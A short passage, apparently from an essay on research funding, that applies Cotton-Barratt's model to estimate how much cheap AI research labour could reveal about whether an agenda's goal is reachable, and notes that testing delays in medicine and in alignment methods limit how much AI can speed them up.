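Cotton-Barratt's model can include AI labour as extra effort. Suppose AI does the equivalent of 29,700 researcher-years on the agenda that has used 300 so far. Total effort is then 100 times as large, and the chance of success is 67 percent if the goal is reachable, or 33 percent allowing for a 50 percent chance that it isn't. Failure after that much work would raise the chance that the goal is unreachable from 50 to 75 percent. Cheap AI labour could therefore teach a funder a lot about an agenda even if it fails, provided that the AI's work is equivalent to human researchers' work. It may be equivalent for proofs, but nobody knows whether it is for choosing definitions.

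The medical base rates may stay more accurate than the mathematical ones as AI speeds up research. Part of the delay in medicine comes from testing treatments on people, and AI can't make a drug's effects appear much sooner. An alignment method that has to be tested on deployed systems faces a similar delay, because a rare failure may take months of use to appear.
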